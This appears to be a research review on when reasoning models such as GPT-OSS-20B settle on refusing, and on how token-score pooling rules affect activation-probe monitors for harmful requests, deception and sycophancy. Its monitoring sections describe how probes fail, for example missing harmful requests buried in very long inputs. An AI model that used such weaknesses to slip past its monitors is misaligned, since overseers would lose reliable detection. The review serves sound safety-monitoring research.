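| Sampling temperature for GPT-OSS-20B | 0.6 | 1.0 |
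| Measure | Standard deviation of graded scores | Variance of refusal or compliance |

Temperature controls how randomly tokens are sampled. A higher temperature should make continuations from the same cut differ more, so it can't explain why Ri and colleagues found less variation. Forcing the model to answer without further reasoning might explain it, because the model then has no chance to reason its way to a different decision.

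They could check this with their existing data by recalculating the continuation variance only for prompts that the model refused in roughly a quarter to three quarters of its full runs. If the variance were still below 0.2 after a fifth of the reasoning, the choice of prompts couldn't explain the disagreement. If it were much higher, it would mean that whether GPT-OSS-20B refuses is usually settled by that point but sometimes settled later.

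Yamaguchi and colleagues selected divided prompts for both R1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, so the choice of prompts doesn't explain the difference between the models. Normalizing position might explain some of it, because the same sentence has a higher normalized position in a shorter chain. One GPT-OSS-20B refusal they print has a chain of thought of only seven short sentences, so even a change after the first sentence would come at position 0.14. Plotting the results by sentence number would show whether GPT-OSS-20B needs more sentences or just writes fewer of them. The two models also differ in size and training, so the comparison can't show which of these matters.

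### Could the gradual average be made of jumps?

Averaging abrupt changes at different positions produces a gradual slope, which could also explain GPT-OSS-20B's gradual curve. If every run had even odds of refusing until a single sentence settled the outcome, and these sentences were spread evenly through the reasoning, the average standard deviation would fall in a straight line from 0.5 to 0.

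Yamaguchi and colleagues also show individual chains from three prompts for each model. In GPT-OSS-20B, these also seem to change more gradually, which is better evidence of gradual change than the average is. But each point is based on only ten continuations. If a chain's true compliance rate stayed at 70% and then jumped to 100%, the estimates before the jump would typically range from about 50% to 90%, and a few that happened to fall in increasing order would look like a steady climb.

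Within a single run, the chance of refusal, p, also can't rise predictably, because its rises and falls have to cancel on average over the possible next sentences, as they do with single tokens. It has to move up and down, jump, or rise slowly with a small risk of a large fall. If p starts at 0.5 and moves up or down by 0.1 with each sentence, it takes 25 sentences on average to reach 0 or 1. A model that settles within seven sentences must usually make larger moves.

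Other tasks show both patterns. Bigelow and colleagues statistically tested individual GPT-3.5 answers for abrupt changes in the predicted outcome. The share of answers with at least one abrupt change ranged from 0% on a simple coin-flip task to 63% on a task about the last letters of names. These changes clustered near the middle of the answer on some tasks and near the end on others. Most answers with no abrupt change had the same likely outcome throughout, as easy refusals would.

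GPT-OSS-20B can also settle on an answer abruptly. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* found that many of the model's reasoning chains on mathematics problems went straight from no clear guess to favoring the final answer.

A single chain can also change gradually. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint toward a wrong answer and chose chains that followed the hint without mentioning it. For each sentence in a chain, they copied the chain up to that point into a prompt without the hint and generated 100 continuations. The chance of the hinted answer usually rose gradually, with no single sentence responsible for most of the increase.

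A model could settle on refusal abruptly or gradually, and the pattern might vary by prompt. Repeating the test on GPT-OSS-20B with 100 continuations per cut should be enough to distinguish the two. Even with ten, plotting each run's standard deviation halfway through the reasoning would help. Abrupt changes would produce one cluster of runs near 0 and another near 0.5, while gradual settling would put many runs in between.

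### A comparison from a grid world

An experiment on the same model, but not on refusal, shows how much a smooth average can hide. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B move through a small grid with walls, a key and a locked door. At each step, the model reasoned and then chose left, right, up or down. The researchers interrupted the reasoning at up to 80 points per decision, made the model choose a move and measured the probability of each option.

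Across 1,276 decisions, the average probability of the move the model eventually made rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the last quarter. The preferred move changed an average of six times per decision before it stabilized, though. The median decision stabilized 49% of the way through the reasoning.

Okcu and colleagues describe the process as gradual because changes of preference become steadily rarer. This fits the averages, but a single decision contains repeated switches, some of which may be small shifts between two moves that are almost equally likely. The median decision also stabilized 32% of the way through in the shortest quarter of chains and 60% of the way through in the longest quarter, so a single curve over normalized position obscures this difference.

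Even when the eventual move already had a probability above 0.9, there was about a 9% chance that the preferred move would change again. Adding a sentence that recommended the second most likely move changed the preferred move every time when the eventual move had a probability below 0.7, and in 62.5% of cases when it had a probability of 0.95 or above. Adding a neutral sentence changed the preferred move in about 10% of cases overall.

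This is only partly comparable to refusal, because the model chooses among four options instead of two, no safety training pushes it toward one of them, and the researchers forced answers instead of regenerating the reasoning. Still, it shows that an outcome can be stable when the model continues on its own but easy to change by editing the text. A commitment point found by regeneration indicates only that the outcome is stable without such edits.

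### Where the decision is stored

Regeneration can't show where a model's activations encode its decision, or whether they encode one at all. All continuations from a cut start from the same text and therefore the same activations, so the method compares different texts but never varies the activations while keeping the text fixed.

If the model refuses in every continuation, the activations at the point where the reasoning was cut may already represent the coming refusal, and the model may use that information later. Or nothing at that point may represent the outcome, and the text may lead the model to the same judgment whenever it reaches the answer. The refusal rate is 100% in both cases, so it can't distinguish them. It also doesn't identify which layer or direction matters.

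To find out, researchers have to change the activations themselves. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that doing this affected refusal less reliably in reasoning models than in chat models.

In the grid world, Okcu and colleagues could use the activations of the last 12 reasoning tokens to predict how decided the model was. But pushing those activations toward a chosen move produced that move in only 3.6% of cases, the same rate as a random push of equal size. Replacing all 12 tokens' activations at one layer with those from another decision produced that decision's move in at most 20.8% of cases. When they instead replaced the reasoning text with text from another decision, the model gave that decision's move an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67.

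One likely reason is that replacing the last 12 tokens' activations leaves the earlier reasoning in place, where the model can still attend to it. The information that determines the choice may be spread over hundreds of tokens rather than held at a single position.

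## Comparing rules for pooling token scores

If a model spreads the information behind its choice over many tokens, a probe that reads only one token will miss some of it. Researchers who want one number for a whole run therefore have to pool token scores, and several experiments have compared pooling rules on the same task. The best rule depends on how long the text is and how much of it carries the signal. Nearly all of these experiments test whether a text contains something, such as a harmful request, and a rule can perform well on that test without showing when anything happened.

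### Six rules and one short burst

Suppose a probe gives ten tokens these scores:

0, 1, 0, 0, 4, 6, 2, 0, 1, 0

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, compare six ways to turn such a list into one number. They can take the mean, the last score or the maximum. The maximum of rolling means averages every window of w consecutive tokens and keeps the highest average. The remaining two rules are weighted averages:

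pooled score = a₁s₁ + … + a_N s_N, where the weights a add up to 1

In softmax weighting, each token's weight is proportional to exp(s/φ), where s is the token's score, so tokens with high scores count for more. A small φ brings the result close to the maximum, and a large φ brings it close to the mean. In learned attention, each weight is proportional to exp(q · h), where h is the token's activation and q is a second vector that the probe learns. A token with a low score can therefore get a high weight.

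| Rule | Ten tokens | Same tokens plus 990 that score 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.4 | 0.014 |
| Last token | 0 | 0 |
| Maximum | 6 | 6 |
| Maximum of rolling means, w = 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Softmax, φ = 1 | 5.6 | 1.8 |
| Softmax, φ = 5 | 2.4 | 0.03 |
| Learned attention | 3.6 | 0.24 |

In the attention row, each of the three burst tokens (4, 6 and 2) gets an assumed weight of 0.3, and the other seven share the remaining 0.1. In the long version, each added token gets as much attention as one of those seven, and together the added tokens reduce the burst's share of the weight from 90% to 6%. Extra text dilutes a weighted average less than it dilutes the mean, but enough of it still makes the burst's contribution small.

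Many other rules are possible. *PoolBench* (2026), a benchmark for pooling, defines 19, including a mean over only the tokens that belong to names.

### Signals spread over the text or held in one word

McKenzie and colleagues trained probes to detect conversations in which a mistake could do serious harm. The probes used activations from one middle layer of Llama-3.3-70B. They were trained on about 8,000 synthetic messages, mostly between 20 and 200 words long, and tested on six outside datasets, including medical conversations.

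Learned attention, softmax weighting and the mean did best, with only small differences between them. The mean did best when there was little training data. Using only the last token did consistently badly. The maximum and the maximum of rolling means came close to the best three on only one dataset of conversations between doctors and patients. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the stakes usually depend on the whole conversation, but may depend on particular words in that dataset.

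This comparison, like most of the others, used a separately trained probe for each rule, so the probes differ in what they learned as well as in how they combine token scores.

*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* repeats part of the test on the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. On real conversations unlike the training data, mean pooling had an AUROC of 0.774 for high stakes, compared with 0.755 for learned attention and about 0.69 for both last-token probes. For deception, mean pooling also scored highest on the combined outside data, at 0.722, but a last-token probe built from a difference of means was close at 0.696.

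The order reversed for sycophancy, which here meant agreeing with a user's false claim. A last-token probe scored highest on new arithmetic questions, at 0.879, and the mean-pooled probes came last. The replies were nearly identical until the final words, which either repeated the user's claim or corrected it, so averaging mixed the informative words with the shared opening. Learned attention stayed competitive because it could learn which tokens to weight most. In one example, it put 38% of its weight on the word that echoed the user's answer.

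The maximum did better in a test on false answers. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) compares it with the mean on three models and four question-answering datasets, using the same features and the same amount of tuning. The maximum won in all twelve combinations, by 1.5 to 2.1 AUROC points on average. On a dataset of long answers, however, it won one comparison and tied the other. (This is the feature-by-feature maximum described earlier, not the highest score.)

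Closely related tasks can favor different rules. In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*, the last token's score was best for detecting text about environmental issues, while the maximum score was best for social issues and corporate governance. The environmental task was the easiest, so the last token may have been good enough there.

### Why weighted averages failed on long inputs

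The tests so far used fairly short texts. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* trains probes on short inputs and tests them on very long ones. The probes used the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The ordinary long inputs averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The researchers built the harmful ones similarly, with the request making up only a small part of each.

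| Probe and rule | Harmful long inputs missed | False alarms on ordinary long inputs | Overall weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.2% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 8.6% |
| Attention, weighted average | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.5% |
| Attention, maximum | 0.0% | 44.0% | 21.9% |
| Attention, highest window average | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| Attention, weighted average, also trained on long inputs | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.4% |

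The overall error also covers short inputs and conversations, and it weights a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

The mean and the attention-weighted average missed most harmful long inputs for the same reason as in the invented example. The researchers say the attention probe raised too many alarms on long inputs, but by their own error rates it raised too few.

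The mean may still have contained some information despite a miss rate of 99%. The researchers set each probe's cutoff on short inputs, and a score that shrinks with length will fall below that cutoff even if it still ranks harmful inputs slightly above harmless ones. Reporting the AUROC on long inputs alone would distinguish a loss of information from a poorly placed cutoff.

The two linear rows give the cleanest comparison, because both use probes trained with the mean and only the final rule differs. The rule in the second row takes the highest value of a moving average that gives the newest token half the weight. This nearly eliminated misses but raised false alarms, and not only on long inputs. On harmless conversations about computer security, the false alarm rate rose from 8% to 75%.

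Taking the plain maximum caused even more false alarms on long inputs, as expected when one high score among hundreds of thousands is enough to trigger one. For further experiments, the researchers chose a compromise, a probe that computes an attention-weighted average within every window of ten tokens and keeps the highest. Text outside a window can't dilute the average inside it, and a single odd token affects the result less than it would affect a plain maximum.

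Training the ordinary attention probe on long inputs worked about as well, so a weighted average can work, but this training took 22 times as much compute.

### Guarding against isolated high scores

A high score can come from a single alarming word in a harmless text. McKenzie and colleagues found that their attention probe flagged a question about collecting a food delivery through an emergency exit, and stopped flagging it once they removed the word "emergency". The problem is worse for scientific questions, where harmless and harmful ones share most of their vocabulary.

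In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) tried to make probes less dependent on such words. To detect requests related to chemical and biological weapons, they averaged the scores in every window of 16 tokens, then took the mean of the eight highest window scores instead of keeping only the top one. During training, they also penalized uneven window scores on harmless examples.

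The table shows results on the chemistry tests. Scores are percentages on a version of AUROC that gives more weight to low false-alarm rates.

| Rule | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest attention-weighted window | 70.1 | 68.0 | 72.4 |
| Softmax weighting of windows | 78.9 | 73.5 | 76.4 |
| Mean of the eight highest windows | 81.0 | 75.5 | 77.6 |
| Same, with the penalty | 81.7 | 76.2 | 78.1 |

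The rule that the Gemini researchers selected ranked last here. Using eight windows gave modest gains, which on Llama were smaller than the variation between training runs, but the ranking was the same in all three models.

It is less clear that the new rule requires separate pieces of evidence, because the windows overlap. One token appears in up to 16 windows, so a single extreme score could raise all eight of the highest-scoring ones. Eight neighboring windows cover only 23 tokens. Much of the protection may therefore come from averaging within windows, which the softmax rule in the table also does. Requiring windows that don't overlap would be a stricter test.

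On the general high-stakes datasets, the full method beat softmax weighting by only 0.3 to 1.1 points, and He and colleagues report that it trailed the best competing probe by up to 1.4 points. Those texts averaged about 300 tokens, compared with about 3,000 for the weapons-related ones. As with Gemini, rules that focus on a small part of the text seem to help more when the text is long.

### The best case for averaging

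Mean pooling can perform poorly for reasons unrelated to averaging. In the first version of *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, a probe that used mean pooling did little better than guessing. The researchers later traced this to rounding and corrected the results. The probe compared two numbers in the thousands that differed by about 1, but the number format could only represent values 8 to 16 apart.

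Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026), in *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, make the strongest case for the mean. They gave Qwen3-14B 1,024 image captions and asked it to imagine each scene. For each caption, they pooled the final-layer activations of the first 128 generated tokens into one vector u. A separate image model turned the matching picture into a vector v. They then made two tables of similarities between examples:

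K(i, j) = uᵢ · uⱼ and L(i, j) = vᵢ · vⱼ

If the pooled activations capture what the captions describe, two captions should be similar in K when their pictures are similar in L. Debiased centered kernel alignment measures the agreement between K and L. It works much like a correlation between the two tables after subtracting row and column averages, and is around 0 for unrelated tables and 1 for a perfect match.

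| Pooling rule | Alignment with the images |
|---|---|
| Mean | 0.411 |
| Maximum of each entry | 0.351 |
| Attention-derived weights | 0.293 |
| Best single token | 0.291 |

A different measure, which checks whether examples have the same nearest neighbors in both tables, gave the same ranking. The researchers also split each run into thirds and found that a mixture of the three matched the images better than any third alone. This was also true for mathematics and science questions, which were compared with written solutions instead of images, and for descriptions of proteins.

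Several controls make an artifact unlikely. When Wang and colleagues paired the captions with the wrong images, the alignment and the benefit of mixing both disappeared. Averaging also doesn't raise the measure automatically. Averaging the prompt's own tokens gave only 0.184, no better than the best tokens near its end, which makes sense because early prompt tokens can't contain information about later ones. Averaging over layers didn't beat the best single layer either.

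The controls don't show why the mean works so well. Wang and colleagues argue that different tokens contain complementary information. Averaging could also help by canceling what is specific to each word. A test with the wrong images can't rule this out because it leaves no shared meaning to recover. Wang and colleagues also found that combining three separate runs of the same caption improved the match, which would fit either explanation.

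The comparison is also somewhat biased against single tokens. The measure needs many examples at once, so "best single token" means the best position across all 1,024 runs. At token 60, the model may be describing the scene in one run and still repeating the question in another. Picking each run's most informative token might give a higher figure.

Even so, this is good evidence that a mean captures what a run is about. The scene stays the same from the first token to the last, so averaging keeps it and removes much of what varies from word to word. Finding when a model decides requires keeping the variation between tokens, because the decision is a change during the run.

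To analyze timing, Wang and colleagues plotted the alignment at each token rather than using the overall mean. They found phases in which the model opened with generic remarks, repeated the prompt, recalled facts and then described the scene. Inserting the phrase "Let me recall what I know" caused a sharp rise in alignment before the model had written anything about the scene. Shuffling the activations within each run removed the phases but didn't change the overall mean.

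### Pooling while the answer is being written

A monitor that reads an answer as the model writes it can pool only the token scores available so far. Guan, Chen and Pan (*When Do Model Internals Help?*, 2026) compared four pooling rules for detecting harmful answers by Qwen2.5-32B, both on complete answers and while the model was still writing.

| Rule | AUROC, complete answers | Harmful answers caught during writing | Median position of first alarm | Safe answers with a false alarm during writing |
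|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.982 | 90.8% | 29% | 8.1% |
| Last token | 0.972 | 61.8% | 26% | 14.5% |
| Rolling means | 0.971 | 91.3% | 14% | 1.7% |
| Learned attention | 0.965 | 82.4% | 15% | 4.7% |

The mean worked best on complete answers, but rolling means worked better while the model was still writing. Both caught almost the same share of harmful answers, but the typical first alarm came 29% of the way through the answer with the mean and 14% with rolling means. The model and the answers were the same, so the difference must come from the probes and their cutoffs. Treating the first alarm as the moment when the model turned harmful would therefore give two different points in the answer, depending on the method.

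Guan and colleagues point out that the position of the first alarm doesn't show whether the alarm came before the harmful content. The medians also include only the answers that each probe caught.

Part of the delay from averaging is predictable. A moving average lags behind a jump in the scores by a fixed number of tokens, which a researcher can subtract. A mean over all tokens so far lags more when the jump comes later, and correcting for that lag requires knowing the shape of the signal.

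### Detecting, predicting and dating

These experiments mix well with refusal research only if one keeps three aims apart.

| Aim | Rules that suit it |
|---|---|
| Detect harmful content anywhere in a text | Mean or learned attention for short texts; highest window averages for brief content in long texts |
| Predict whether the model will refuse | Score at a fixed token just before the answer; learned attention trained on outcomes |
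| Find when the outcome was settled | No pooling over the whole run; a score for each token or short segment, checked by regeneration |

For detection, it doesn't matter where in the text the evidence is or whether the model later changes course. A reasoning model may recognize a harmful request, discuss it at length and then comply. A rule that reports harm in that run is correct, even though it would be wrong if used to predict whether the model refuses.

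A score for predicting the outcome should reflect the latest state of the run. The end of the template region or of the reasoning is a more useful place to read it than the end of a message, because the model is about to start its answer. Reading there also captures a late drop in the refusal score, which a mean over the run would mostly hide. The last token did badly on high-stakes conversations, where it was only the end of someone's message. None of the comparisons in this section tested pooling rules on refusal, so this recommendation is based on the earlier experiments with single positions.

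The mean of a run's token scores can predict perfectly whether the model refuses without showing when it decided to. Suppose that complying runs score 0 on every token and that refusing runs of 100 tokens jump from 0 to 1, after token 20 in one model and after token 80 in another. The refusing runs then have means of 0.8 and 0.2, respectively. Both are above 0, so the AUROC is 1 for both models. A researcher who knew that every refusing run made exactly one such jump could calculate its position from the mean, but how the scores change during a run is what the researcher is trying to find out.

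Learned attention has a similar limitation, although its weights point to particular tokens. Once a model has decided to refuse, every later activation can contain that information. The probe will give more weight to the tokens where that information is easiest to read, which may come long after the decision.

Scoring tokens separately avoids these problems but needs a probe that works at every position. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) applied directions fitted at the last token to every token and kept the maximum score. AUROC fell in all six cases, by up to 0.10. Directions fitted on all tokens might have done better, but the paper didn't test any. The drop supports the earlier caution about applying a refusal direction from the template region deep inside a chain of thought.

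Averaging can still help locate when something happened if the segments are short. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) tries to identify the step at which an AI agent's run went wrong. On one dataset, a basic version of the method found the right step in 39% of cases when it averaged the activations within each step, and in 29% when it used only the step's last token. Averaging also did better in most other comparisons. The paper's explanation is that the last token mostly reflects what comes next.

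This kind of average removes the order of tokens within a step but keeps the order of the steps. Averaging the refusal score within each sentence of the reasoning would do the same, reducing noise while still showing which sentence a change occurs in. Regeneration experiments already cut the reasoning between sentences, so researchers could plot each sentence's average next to the refusal rate at the cut that follows it.
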